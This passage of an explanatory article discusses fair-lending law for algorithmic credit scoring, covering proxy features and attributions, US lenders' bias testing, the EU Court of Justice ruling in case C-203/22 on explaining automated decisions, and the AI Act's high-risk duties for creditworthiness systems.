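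Findings about proxies are likely to matter more under a test of intent, and attributions support them only weakly. Whether an excluded characteristic such as race receives a nonzero attribution depends on the type of attribution, and two auditors who each retrain a model may rank a postcode and a similarly important feature differently. Whoever produces an explanation can also manipulate it. An auditor with access to the model and the applicants' outcomes can check many claims directly, but a plaintiff may have only a rejection letter.

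The change may also lead lenders to produce less evidence. In the interviews, lenders tested their models mainly because they expected examiners to ask about testing, and were less worried about private lawsuits. One lawyer warned that testing without a legal requirement could increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results could be used against it. Even before the new rule, the CFPB had announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based only on statistical evidence. Lenders still have reasons to test, including state law and the Fair Housing Act, but a credit card company subject to fewer of these rules may stop.

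### Explanations of credit scores in the European Union

EU data protection law gives applicants a right to a fuller explanation, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

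The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

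This goes further than a US rejection letter, but it still explains only how the company reached its result, not whether having savings, for example, makes people more likely to pay their bills.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Lenders will have to assess how the systems they use affect fundamental rights, and people will have a right to an explanation of a system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027.

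The duty to examine training data is the requirement most relevant to structural bias, because it applies before anyone explains a prediction. A provider could find that one group has shorter credit histories or more recorded defaults, but to learn why, it would need information about past lending, wages and neighbourhoods that credit files do not usually contain.
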